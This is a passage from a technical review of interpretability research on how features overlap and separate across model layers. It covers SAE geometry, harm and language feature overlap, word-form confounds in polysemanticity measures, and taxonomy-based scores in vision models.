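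variance along axis i ∝ i^slope

They fitted the slope to the 100 largest eigenvalues and got −0.24 at layer 0, −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.25 at layer 24. If the eigenvalues followed the fitted lines exactly, the slopes would have these consequences:

| Layer | Slope | Variance of axis 1 relative to axis 100 | Share of variance on the ten widest axes | Equivalent number of equal axes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
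| 0 | −0.24 | 3.0 | 16% | 93 |
| 12 | −0.47 | 8.7 | 26% | 71 |
| 24 | −0.25 | 3.2 | 17% | 93 |

The last column connects the slope to overlap. It is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, and its inverse is the average squared overlap between two points of the cloud, relative to their lengths. Within these hundred dimensions, the average squared overlap between two randomly chosen features is about a third higher at layer 12 than at either end. This difference is real but modest, and it is an average over all pairs, so it doesn't show how much any particular pair overlaps.

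Li and colleagues suggest that the middle layers may act as a bottleneck that compresses information into fewer directions. Feature splitting in the SAEs could also steepen the slope, because many units with similar directions stretch the cloud along one axis even if the model has stored nothing new. The eigenvalues of the raw activations fall off much more slowly than those of the SAE features, which makes this more plausible.

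The slope describes the overall shape of the cloud, and clustering entropy is meant to capture the clumps inside it. Li and colleagues define it as

clustering entropy = H_gauss − H_features

H_gauss is the entropy of a Gaussian cloud with the same variances, which is the highest entropy any cloud with those variances can have. H_features is an estimate of the real cloud's entropy, based on the distance from each feature to its k-th nearest neighbour. Clumped features have close neighbours, which lowers H_features. In 100 dimensions, bringing every neighbour 10% closer while keeping the variances fixed would lower H_features by about 10.5 and raise the clustering entropy by the same amount. High clustering entropy therefore means that a feature overlaps a good deal with a few neighbours, whatever its overlap with the average feature.

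The published result is ambiguous. Li and colleagues write that the cloud is strongly clustered, particularly in the middle layers, and also that clustering entropy is reduced there. By their definition, stronger clustering should increase clustering entropy. The two statements are consistent if the plotted curve is H_features itself, but Li and colleagues don't say whether it is. The printed formula for H_gauss also lacks the usual factor of one half before the sum of the log eigenvalues. If the code omits it too, changes in the cloud's volume would distort the comparison between layers. The eigenvalue slope is a much safer measure than clustering entropy.

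To test what nearness in the cloud means, Li and colleagues grouped layer 12 features by how often they were active in the same 256-token blocks of text, without using their directions. One group was active mainly on code and mathematics. A simple classifier could predict a feature's group from its direction far better than from random directions. Features that point in similar directions also tend to be active in the same blocks, more so at layer 12 than at layer 0. So by the middle of the model, an overlap between the directions for religion and violence may partly reflect how often the two subjects appear in the same passage.

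### Overlap between two chosen concepts

An auditor usually starts with two concepts and wants one number per layer. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, apply such a measure to three chat models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT). They asked each model thousands of ethically doubtful questions about technology, in eight languages, and other language models judged whether each answer was harmful. For each layer and language, they picked the five SAE features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best identified the language of the question. They took all of these readings at the last token of the prompt.

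For two sets of features A and B, the overlap is

overlap(A, B) = average over each a in A of the highest cosine between a and any b in B

Suppose A has two features. One has cosines of 0.1 and 0.7 with the two features in B, and the other has 0.2 and 0.3. The best matches are 0.7 and 0.3, which average to an overlap of 0.5. Starting from B instead gives 0.45, so the order of the two sets matters a little.

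Upadhyaya and Sikdar also use Jaccard similarity to measure how many features the two sets share, but this can miss different features that have similar directions. In Qwen's late layers, the harm and language features for Hindi have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.09, although their directions have an overlap of 0.57. Two sets of five that share one feature have a Jaccard similarity of 0.11, so the Hindi sets share less than one feature per layer on average.

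They divide each model's layers into early, middle and late thirds and average the overlap within each. They then express it as a z-score:

z = (overlap − mean over all the model's layers) / standard deviation over the same layers

These are the averages over the eight languages:

| Model | Features compared with language features | Early | Middle | Late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | harm | −0.53 | −0.01 | +0.60 |
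| Qwen | harm | −0.59 | +0.12 | +0.54 |
| Gemma | harm | +0.23 | +0.32 | −0.55 |
| Llama | harmless | +0.32 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| Gemma | harmless | +0.53 | −0.38 | −0.15 |

The harmless features are the five that best predict a safe answer or a refusal. In Qwen, their overlap with language also rises with depth, to +0.33 in the last third of the layers.

Overlap between harm and language rises steadily with depth in Llama and Qwen, except for English in Qwen, whose overlap in late layers is 0.66 standard deviations below average. In Gemma, overlap is slightly above average until the last third of the layers and then falls. For harmless features, overlap is highest in the early layers in both Llama and Gemma. The steady rise that the entanglement hypothesis predicts therefore appears only for harm features in Llama and Qwen.

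The z-scores average zero over all the layers of one model by construction, so a high score in a late layer forces a low score somewhere else. They show where overlap peaks, but not whether it is large there. The raw values average 0.30 in Llama's late layers and 0.34 in Qwen's, far above the 0.02 or so that random directions in a space of Llama's width would score. But SAE features aren't random directions, so a better baseline would be the overlap at the same layer between language and an unrelated concept, such as cookery. The study doesn't include one.

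Upadhyaya and Sikdar report that no feature in the early layers carries much information about whether the answer will be harmful. The five "harm" features there are the most informative available but still carry little information, yet their overlap with the language features in Llama is already between 0.15 and 0.27. The later rise in overlap may therefore show a harm concept forming close to the language features. It can't show two established concepts moving closer together, because the harm concept hardly exists in the early layers.

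Late layers also prepare the next token, and a refusal in Hindi starts with a Hindi word. A feature that promotes that word would be informative about both safety and language. This could explain some of the late overlap in Qwen, but not why Gemma behaves differently. The SAEs are another possible cause. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained their own for Llama and Qwen, with about 33,000 and 115,000 features respectively. For Gemma, they used Google's SAEs, which have about 16,000 features and a different design.

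The same measure can compare the harm features of two languages. Their overlap is low in the early layers of all three models. It peaks in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, and in the late layers of Qwen, where it reaches 0.68 for Arabic and Russian. In Llama, harm features diverge across languages after the middle layers, while their overlap with language identity keeps growing. These findings are compatible, since features that are more specific to one language should resemble those of other languages less.

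### The depth at which a concept becomes separable

A concept can also be followed on its own, by asking at each layer how easily one can tell texts that express it from texts that don't. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, a single-author preprint first posted in May 2026 and corrected in August, Henry (2026) measures this for seven concepts, including credibility, negation and causation, in 35 models. For texts of two contrasting kinds, A and B, the separation at layer l is

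S(l) = ‖mean of A − mean of B‖ / √(½ (tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B))

The numerator is the distance between the average activation vectors of the two kinds. In the denominator, tr Σ is the total variance of one kind around its own average. Henry plots S(l) over all layers and cuts the curve at the low points between its peaks. Each segment is a Concept Allocation Zone, and a concept has an average of 2.20 zones per model. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, credibility has a weak zone around layer 9 and its main peak at layer 45, while negation peaks at layer 13. By design, the segments cover every layer of the model, so a zone can be wide. The zone for causation in GPT-2 XL spans all 48 layers.

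Henry suggests that concepts may become entangled again near the output, and the mean decay ratio of 0.848 from a companion study implies that separation falls by about 15% between a concept's last peak and the final layer. But S(l) is an imperfect guide to entanglement. If two kinds of text differ by 4 units along one direction and vary by 1 unit in each of 100 directions, S is only 0.4, although a single cut along the right direction would classify about 98% of them correctly. S also measures one concept at a time, so it can't show when two concepts are easy to detect along the same direction. None of Henry's seven advance predictions held up. The order in which concepts form was nearly unrelated across models (a median rank correlation of 0.05), but picking each concept's tallest peak instead of its highest-scoring zone raised this to 0.43. Claims that one concept forms earlier than another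 therefore depend on how each concept's depth is chosen.

### The average depth of relations between concepts

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, looked at pairs of words. They trained linear probes at each layer of Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B to tell whether two words were synonyms, antonyms, a specific term and its general category (in either order), or unrelated. To summarise where a relation is readable, they calculated a centre of mass, with a_l for the probe's accuracy at layer l:

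centre of mass = Σ l × a_l / Σ a_l

Dividing the centre of mass by the index of the last layer puts it between 0 and 1. It came out near 0.5 for every relation in every model, but this is not strong evidence for the middle layers, because a probe that is equally accurate at every layer also gives exactly 0.5. If accuracy in a six-layer model rises steadily from 0.46 to 0.56, the centre of mass is 0.52, almost the same as with no trend. Subtracting the lowest accuracy from every layer before averaging gives 0.73 for the same curve.

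Real accuracy was also fairly flat across layers. The best layer beat the average layer by 0.02 to 0.07 in all but one case, and the confidence intervals for the peak's location were wide. Diera and Scherp acknowledge that the signal is diffuse, and their data are compatible with a gentle peak in the middle, a gentle rise, or no real trend.

The study also found that, beyond the embedding layer, the cosine similarity between whole word vectors is nearly the same for synonyms and antonyms, with only a slight difference returning at the end of Llama. A linear probe on Llama still identifies antonyms with an accuracy of up to 0.98, so the two relations can remain linearly separable even as the vectors become more similar.

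### A turning point in the middle, at least in Gemma

These results suggest that the overall arrangement of a layer's features reaches a turning point in the middle layers rather than following a steady trend. In Gemma-2-2B, the map of everyday things splits and recombines, the eigenvalue slope is steepest at layer 12, and the share of features tied to a recognisable group of tokens is lowest in the middle, as Liu and Deng found. The split and the steep slope may be parts of the same change, because two clusters that move apart stretch the cloud of features along the line between them. Features in the same cluster then overlap more and features in different clusters may overlap less, so overlap in the middle layers depends more on which two features are compared.

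All three results come from one model, though, and may all stem from its use of a single table of token vectors for both input and output. If features near the input and near the output both lie close to vectors in that table, the two clouds should have similar shapes, which would explain why the slopes at layers 0 and 24 are almost identical. Measuring the slope in Llama, which has separate input and output tables, would test this. If Llama's slope also returned to its starting value, the turning point would look like a general effect of depth.

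Neither pattern is reliable for a particular pair of concepts. Harm and language draw closer with depth in Llama and Qwen but move apart in Gemma's late layers. Food and electronic devices separate with depth in one model, even though its map as a whole recombines.

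## Same word or same meaning: a confound in measures of mixed features

A shared word can confound measures of polysemanticity, much as Yan and colleagues' search for "fox" found Fox News because it matched the word rather than the animal. Suppose a neuron is active on "bank" in a sentence about loans and in a sentence about a river. A standard count treats these as two unrelated meanings, and so as evidence of superposition. But the neuron may just respond to the word "bank", in which case it isn't compressing two concepts into one unit.

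*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) measures how much of the overlap between meanings comes from shared words. (Polysemy is when a word has several meanings, whereas polysemanticity is a property of units inside a model.) In all nine models tested, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. This imbalance shrinks with depth in most of the models, which affects comparisons of mixing between early and late layers.

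### Four kinds of sentence pair

Ait Hou and Hwa compare pairs of sentences, each with one target word. The two target words can be the same or different, and so can their meanings:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same word | "bank" (loans) and "bank" (loans) | "bank" (loans) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" (loans) and "lender" | "bank" (loans) and "violin" |

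They record the MLP neuron activations at the target word in each sentence, then take the cosine between the two sentences' activations. The two senses of "bank" scored higher than "bank" and "lender", and the unrelated words scored lowest. If overlap came mainly from meaning, "bank" and "lender" would have scored higher than the two senses of "bank".

The sentences come from SemCor, a collection of 1960s American texts in which people marked the dictionary sense of each word. Ait Hou and Hwa selected 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses and 5 to 15 sentences for each sense. They left out verbs like "get" and "take", whose dictionary senses differ more in grammar than in meaning. Only 251 of the 407 words have a synonym that occurs often enough in the texts. The nine models range from 110 million to 70 billion parameters and include GPT-2, three Pythia models and two LLaMA-2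 models.

The comparison somewhat favours word form, because two occurrences of "bank" are exactly the same word, while synonyms have only roughly the same meaning. The experiment therefore probably underestimates how much overlap comes from meaning.

### The lexical contribution ratio

Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the four averages in one number, the lexical contribution ratio:

R_lex = (same word, different meaning − synonyms) / (same word, same meaning − unrelated words)

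The ratio divides the extra overlap from sharing a word rather than a meaning by the full range of overlap, from pairs that share both to pairs that share neither. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average overlap is .117 for one word with two meanings and .076 for synonyms, a difference of .041. The ratio is 0.45, so the full range is about .041 / 0.45 = .09. This is approximate because the published figures are averages over 80 layers.

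Suppose that sharing a word adds L to the overlap, sharing a meaning adds M, and the two effects add up. The ratio is then (L − M) / (L + M), which is different from the share that comes from word form, L / (L + M). For LLaMA-2-70B, L is about .066 and M about .025, so the ratio is about 45%, but word form accounts for a little over 70% of the range. A ratio of zero would mean that word and meaning contribute equally.

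This calculation assumes that the two effects are additive. Ait Hou and Hwa report an interaction between them of less than 0.04 in every model and call it small. An interaction of 0.04 would be small next to a range of 0.5, but it is nearly half of LLaMA-2-70B's range. If the interaction in that model is close to 0.04, the split between word and meaning is unreliable.

### The ratio at different depths

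In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. If the effects add up, sharing a word adds about 6.5 times as much overlap as sharing a meaning in the first layer, and 1.8 times as much in the last. Other models are less regular:

| Model | First layer | Near the middle | Last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | .735 | .423 | .290 |
| BERT | .662 | .367 | .209 |
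| ELECTRA | .686 | .250 | .542 |
| Pythia-12B | .913 | .422 | .288 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | .911 | .476 | .261 |

Ait Hou and Hwa write that the ratio decreases with depth in all models, but ELECTRA's ratio more than doubles between the middle and the end. LLaMA-2-13B drops to 0.262 by layer 10, climbs to 0.476 at layer 20 and then drops again. LLaMA-2-70B stays around 0.35 to 0.45 for most of its depth. The ratio also depends on the text. On Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns, GPT-2's ratio falls from 0.98 to 0.57, which is about twice its final value on SemCor.

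The fall in GPT-2 is a problem for anyone who compares a raw polysemanticity score across layers. Suppose that each of two layers has 100 neurons:

| | Early layer | Late layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons active on two meanings of one word | 60 | 30 |
| Neurons active on unrelated concepts in different words | 20 | 40 |
| Raw count of polysemantic neurons | 80 | 70 |

The raw count falls slightly, even though twice as many neurons mix unrelated concepts. In a model like GPT-2, shared words can therefore hide a rise in mixing with depth, but they can't easily create the appearance of one. So they probably don't explain the narrowing gap between first and second concepts that Mahran and Simbeck found in their small model, unless that model behaves more like ELECTRA.

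Some of the overlap between senses may come from missing context. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at "bank" in "The bank of the river" its only context is "The". That isn't enough to determine which sense is meant, so the overlap will be high at every depth. BERT and ELECTRA also use the words that follow, and their ratios fall faster in the first half of the model. But Ait Hou and Hwa found no significant correlation between the ratio and the word's position in the sentence, which is some evidence that the effect isn't large.

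### Senses that look closer near the output

Cosine overlap may also exaggerate how similar two senses are in late layers. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares the residual-stream vectors of the same word in two contexts, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. In Qwen, the median cosine distance rose from 0.38 in early layers to 0.63 in the middle, then fell to 0.42 in late layers. The other two models also peaked in the middle. But when Scott and colleagues applied the output head at every layer, the next-token predictions for the two senses kept diverging until the last layers.

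Two senses can have similar vectors and still lead to very different predictions. Ait Hou and Hwa also found that overlap is high in early layers, lowest in the middle and partly recovers at the end for all four kinds of pair. Since these include pairs of unrelated words, an increase in late-layer overlap between two concepts may be a general effect of the layer and not specific to those concepts. The lexical contribution ratio partly corrects for this because both its numerator and its denominator are differences.

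Scott and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect the model's predictions by swapping the word's vector between the two sentences and letting the model continue. After swaps in the late layers, about 95% of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the other sentence, but this is nearly guaranteed because the output head reads its prediction from that vector. Swaps in the middle layers are better evidence because they transferred roughly 55–80% of the top ten tokens. Meaning is therefore largely in place well before the last layers.

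### Sense-blind and sense-selective neurons

To classify single neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa compare each neuron's activations on the two senses of a word:

selectivity = |mean on sense A − mean on sense B| / pooled standard deviation

A neuron is sense-selective for the word if this value exceeds 2. It is sense-blind if the value is below 0.5 and the neuron's activation is above the median. In each layer of GPT-2, about 22 to 27 of the 3,072 neurons are sense-selective, which is fewer than 1%.

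The number is small partly because the threshold is high. Ait Hou and Hwa call 2 the conventional mark of a large effect, but the usual convention is 0.8. Many neurons that respond quite differently to the two senses therefore belong to neither group. Small samples can also produce false positives. With only five sentences per sense and normally distributed activations, about 1.3% of neurons with no real preference would exceed 2 by chance. With ten sentences per sense, about 0.03% would.

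Ait Hou and Hwa provide the best evidence for neurons that respond to word form. Without using sense labels, they searched for neurons that respond consistently to a given word and more strongly to it than to other words. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these form detectors were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective.

"Sense-blind" describes single neurons, though, and a group of them can still carry information about meaning. In one test, a linear probe identified the sense only 41.9% of the time from sense-blind neurons, compared with 91.1% from selective neurons. In another test, on 20 words from Wikipedia, accuracy was 83.6% with sense-blind neurons, 89.8% with the most selective quarter of neurons, and 88.3% with all neurons. Many weak preferences can add up when a classifier has enough examples to learn from.

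### Wider autoencoders and feature 5132

Ait Hou and Hwa ran the same comparison on existing SAEs for GPT-2. They count a feature as active for a word if it responds to more than 30% of the sentences for either sense. These are the average shares of active features that are sense-blind:

| Layer | SAE with 32,000 features | SAE with 128,000 features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
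| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

Across these SAEs and another set for a Pythia model, the share ranges from 18 to 36%. Making the SAE four times wider slightly raised the share at every layer but the last. That makes sense if the model has a direction for the word "bank". An SAE that finds this direction is describing the model correctly, even though the feature covers more than one meaning.

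An earlier study, *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025), found that width does help. It tested whether the most active feature on a word changes when the word's meaning changes and stays the same otherwise. In GPT-2 small, accuracy improved with SAE width up to about 64 times the width of the layer. The two SAEs in the table are about 43 and 171 times as wide as the layer, so even the narrower one may already have most of that improvement. The measures also differ, since a word's strongest feature can change with its meaning while several weaker ones stay the same.

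Minegishi and colleagues also report that, from about layer 6 onwards, different meanings of a word more often have different top features. This may not mean that senses separate better with depth, because their control shows that an SAE with random activations gets the highest possible score on this measure. Reconstruction error also rises with depth, so noisier SAEs could explain part of the trend.

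Neuronpedia's label for feature 5132 in the smaller SAE at layer 8, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", is misleading. Ait Hou and Hwa found that the feature responds about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church", "kick" and "cell", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes word form.

The label is clearly wrong, since a detector for the word "church" should be inactive on "kick", but the paper's conclusion doesn't follow either. A feature that is active on almost half of all inputs will be active on both senses of most words, whatever it represents, which could be something as general as a grammatical category. The sense-blind group therefore includes features that aren't about any particular word, so 18–36% is an upper estimate of the share of active features that encode word form.

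### Removing neurons and editing facts

To test what the neurons do, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of chosen neurons at the target word with their averages. They did this in every layer of GPT-2 for 53 words, with 142 neurons in each group, and measured the change in perplexity, the model's uncertainty about the text. Specificity is the difference in this change between the two senses.

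| Neurons removed | Selective for A | Selective for B | Sense-blind | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change on sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Change on sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The two selective groups are on average 6.6 times as specific as the sense-blind group. But removing random neurons changed perplexity on sense A by 0.64, while removing the neurons selective for sense A changed it by only 0.55. Only the result for sense B clearly stands out. In models of up to 345 million parameters, removing selective neurons changed the model's predictions 3 to 5 times as much as removing other groups, but the ratio fell to between 1.2 and 2.1 in models of 12 to 13 billion.

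They also used ROME, which changes a fact in a model by rewriting the weights of one MLP layer, to try to change the prediction for one sense of a word without disturbing the other. Selectivity was 0.519 with the standard method, 0.540 when only sense-selective neurons could change, and 0.512 when only sense-blind ones could. The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.002) but small.

### Correcting the score

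Ait Hou and Hwa propose subtracting the expected effect of word form from a neuron's polysemanticity score:

adjusted score = raw score − R_lex × (average raw score in the layer) × F

F is 1 if the neuron is a form detector and 0 otherwise. Suppose a form detector has a raw score of 0.80 and the layer average is 0.50. The adjusted score is 0.80 − 0.735 × 0.50 = 0.43 in GPT-2's first layer and 0.80 − 0.29 × 0.50 = 0.66 in its last. The correction is larger in early layers, so a raw score that is flat across depth would rise with depth after correction.

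The size of the correction is questionable because the correction treats the ratio as the share of the score caused by word form. If the ratio were zero, word and meaning would contribute equally, yet the correction would leave the score unchanged. The correction also needs texts labelled by sense, which auditors rarely have. In GPT-2, it removes the polysemantic label from 6.5% of flagged neurons at layer 6 and 10.4% on average across layers.

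These percentages are hard to interpret because Ait Hou and Hwa don't define the raw score. The same problem affects their estimate that about 57% of the input pairs activating flagged neurons share a word. That estimate covers only inputs with ambiguous words, and they chose all 407 target words for their ambiguity.

They also tried removing word form from the activations directly. For each of 62 words, they subtracted the average activations for its synonyms from the average activations for the word itself, then found the main directions of these differences. Removing 20 such directions lowered the ratio by 37% in GPT-2 and 51% in a Pythia model with a billion parameters. After they removed 50, synonyms overlapped more than two senses of one word did. This method would be easier to apply because it needs synonyms rather than sense labels.

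The published numbers need checking, though. When the directions are removed, overlap between senses supposedly rises and overlap between synonyms falls, which would widen the gap between the two overlaps instead of closing it. The figures mostly fit if both signs are reversed. In addition, the starting ratio for GPT-2 is 0.65 in this test, while the values by layer average 0.48. The smaller set of words may explain the difference.

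### Compound words in early layers

Shared words can't explain all the mixing in early layers. For each of 21 compounds, such as "social security" and "prime factors", *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) searched Pythia models for neurons that respond to the compound but not to either word in other pairs. Many neurons made this distinction almost perfectly on the test data. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

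These phrases have no words in common, so the neurons are polysemantic in the sense defined earlier. The model can still identify a phrase by combining several neurons. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 on "social security". Each also reaches 1.5 on some other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of the three. Their activations sum to 3 for "social security" and at most 1.5 for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons in one layer whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they tested.

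Phrases are well suited to superposition because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so features for different phrases are never active together and interference stays low. Gurnee and colleagues also looked for the large input weights and negative offsets that toy networks use to store many features, and found them mainly in the first quarter of the layers. This is indirect evidence that superposition among neurons is greatest in early layers. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seem to respond to one kind of text, such as code written in the Go language or US patent documents. The Go neuron is active on the word "return" only when the surrounding text is Go code. They caution that it is extremely difficult to prove that a neuron responds to only one kind of text, since it might also respond to something very rare.

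They also show why it is risky to label features from their top examples. One of the phrase neurons responds to "prime factors" and many other phrases. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who saw only those examples would think it was a neuron for German.

### How long word form persists

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that word form continues to affect later layers in tests on whole sentences. The test compares a sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that reuses its words. For "The nurse thanked the doctor", the paraphrase might be "The doctor received thanks from the nurse" and the distractor "The doctor thanked the nurse". A layer succeeds if the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than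 either is to the distractor. If distances were random, it would succeed a third of the time.

They applied this test to every layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, and to models trained to judge similarity of meaning. Errors caused by shared words became less common in later layers but never disappeared. Even the specialised models often failed when only an attribute or a relation changed, as in the nurse and doctor example.

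Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify the current token from its vector. The probes did best in early layers, worst around the middle, and somewhat better later, before declining again near the output. The middle layers were also where shared words caused the most errors in the sentence test. So a word can strongly affect similarity between sentences at a depth where a linear probe has trouble identifying it, which is a reason not to rely on token probes alone to decide where word form stops mattering.

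The effect also appears in model editing. After changing a fact with an editing method called AlphaEdit, Rizwan and colleagues tested prompts about unrelated facts. The model's most likely next token changed for 56.6% of prompts worded like the edited one, and for 49.3% of prompts worded differently. Shared wording made the damage worse, but most of the damage occurred even without it.

### Does the cause matter to an auditor?

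An auditor might object that a unit active on both meanings of a word is confusing either way, whether it represents the word or two compressed concepts. For example, if a feature responds to "mass" in texts about Catholic services and in texts about mass shootings, she can't tell from its activation alone which subject a text is about.

There is good evidence that features tied to particular words can be mistaken for features that represent reasoning. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected the 100 SAE features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. When they inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into ordinary text, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, depending on the combination. For 248 of the remaining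 features, another language model wrote ordinary texts that activated the feature and paraphrased reasoning texts to avoid activating it. None of the 248 qualified as a reasoning feature.

This test is demanding, because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. It would help to know how often a feature for something simple, such as French text, would pass it. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could be spread over many features. But their results show that an auditor can't trust a label just because the feature separates two sets of texts well.

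The objection holds for reading a single unit, but an auditor who finds an overlap between religion and violence needs to know whether it comes from the word "mass". If it does, it isn't evidence that the model connects the two subjects. She can check by replacing "mass" with "liturgy" in the religious texts and "mass shooting" with "gun attack" in the violent ones. If the shared feature is no longer active, the overlap came from the word. If it stays active, she has a stronger case that the concepts themselves are linked.

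A feature that responds to the word "mass" whatever its meaning could still cause harm if later layers use it to predict violent words in a text about a church service. To test this, she could ablate the feature on religious texts that contain "mass" and see whether violent continuations become less likely. The audit should also include prompts that share words with the ones under study but ask about something else, as Rizwan and colleagues recommend for any test of an intervention on a model.

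## Vision models and a withdrawn result: telling a broad feature from a mixed one

Testing a unit on prompts that share no words doesn't settle whether it is broad or polysemantic, because someone still has to decide which concepts belong together. In image datasets, the labels already group the concepts. ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree. In that tree, a Pembroke is a kind of corgi, and a corgi is a kind of dog. If a unit responds to orcas and grey whales, a researcher can find the smallest category that contains both and calculate how much of that category the unit responds to.

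### Whole categories in DINOv2

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, applied this idea to DINOv2, a 40-layer image model that learned from photographs without labels. They trained an SAE on each layer's class token, a single vector that summarises the whole image. For each SAE feature, they listed the ImageNet classes that activate it and found the smallest category containing all of them, known as the lowest common ancestor. They then calculated two scores:

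height = average number of steps up the tree from each listed class to that category

ontological coverage = (number of listed classes) / (number of ImageNet classes in that category)

An invented tree of twelve classes shows how the scores behave. It has two whales and four dogs under "animals", and three woodwinds and three ships under "artefacts".

| Classes that activate the feature | Smallest shared category | Height | Coverage |
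| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| orca | orca | 0 | 1 |
| orca, grey whale | whales | 1 | 2/2 = 1 |
| corgi, beagle | dogs | 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| orca, corgi | animals | 2 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| orca, grey whale, submarine | everything | 3 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

A feature with high coverage and a height above zero is broad and coherent. Coverage alone can't identify broad features, because every single-class feature has a coverage of 1. Coverage can also be very low for a mostly coherent feature with one stray class, as the last row shows. On the full ImageNet tree, that feature's coverage could be as low as 0.003.

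At layer 24, most DINOv2 features respond either to one class or to many dissimilar ones. One exception responds to seven bird species and has a coverage of 0.119, which implies that ImageNet has 59 bird classes. More features have high coverage in later layers. At layer 36, 90 features respond to several classes and have full coverage, including features for whales, woodwind instruments, warships, and sharks and rays. Olson and colleagues traced which parts of an image drive the whale feature. It seems to respond to the animals themselves, so it is probably not just a feature for open sea.

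These 90 are under 1% of the layer's 12,288 units, but they are hard to explain by chance. Across all 40 layers, 479 SAE features had coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 among the same number of random vectors and none among the model's own 61,440 coordinates.

The growth with depth is harder to interpret. In a companion paper, *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the same group trained a linear classifier on the class token at every layer and found that the early layers contain almost no information about the image. The SAEs reconstruct those vectors very easily and with few active units. The class token starts out the same for every image and has to collect information from the rest of the model. An increase in whole-category features may therefore show when the summary gets written and say little about how concepts change once the model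 has them. DINOv2 might already represent whales at layer 15, in the vectors for individual patches of the image. (The companion paper's discussion says that early layers align better with the taxonomy, which contradicts its own results.)

Low coverage is also weaker evidence than high coverage. A feature for open sea that responded to whales, warships and lighthouses would be coherent but score close to zero, because WordNet has no category for things found at sea. Researchers could score a language model's features in the same way, since WordNet covers English nouns, but they would often run into this problem. For example, marriage and wealth belong to different branches of the tree, however closely the novels in Mahran and Simbeck's corpus connect them.

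### Averages that confuse breadth with mixing

A different taxonomy score avoids the problem of the single stray class. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses iNaturalist, a dataset of photographs labelled by species. It takes the 16 images that activate a unit most, finds the lowest common ancestor of every pair, and averages the depths of these ancestors in the tree of life. A depth of 2 means that two images share a phylum, and 7 means they show the same species. One stray image affects only 15 of the 120 pairs, so it changes the average only a little.

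However, the average doesn't distinguish a broad unit from a mixed one. Suppose eight of a unit's top images show one species of butterfly and eight show one species of gull. The 56 pairs within a species have depth 7, and the 64 pairs across species share only the animal kingdom, at depth 1, so the average is 3.8. A coherent unit for perching birds, an order with many families, would score about 4.

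Scores based on similarity have the same weakness. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) use a monosemanticity score, the average similarity between the images that activate a unit, weighted by how strongly they activate it. They treat a low score as a sign that the concept is abstract, so a unit for tennis should score lower than one for tennis rackets. This is reasonable if the unit is known to be coherent, but a unit for tennis rackets and pine cones would also get a low score. If scores fell with depth, that would be equally consistent with concepts becoming more abstract and with units becoming more mixed.

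### The polysemanticity index

Another approach is to check whether the images that activate a unit fall into separate groups. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* does this for ResNet-50, an image classifier. Its units are channels, each of which looks for the same pattern across the whole image. For each channel, the researchers collect the 50 image patches that activate it most. They turn each patch into a vector with CLIP, a model that places images and text in one shared space, and then sort the vectors into two to five clusters. The index combines three scores:

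- S measures how well separated the clusters are. For each patch, it is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. It is averaged over patches.
- Q measures how well the clusters match the class labels of the images. It is 0 if clusters and labels are independent and 1 if they match exactly.
- D measures how clearly one can name each cluster. It is the gap between the cluster's similarity to its best-matching text prompt and to its second-best, averaged over clusters.

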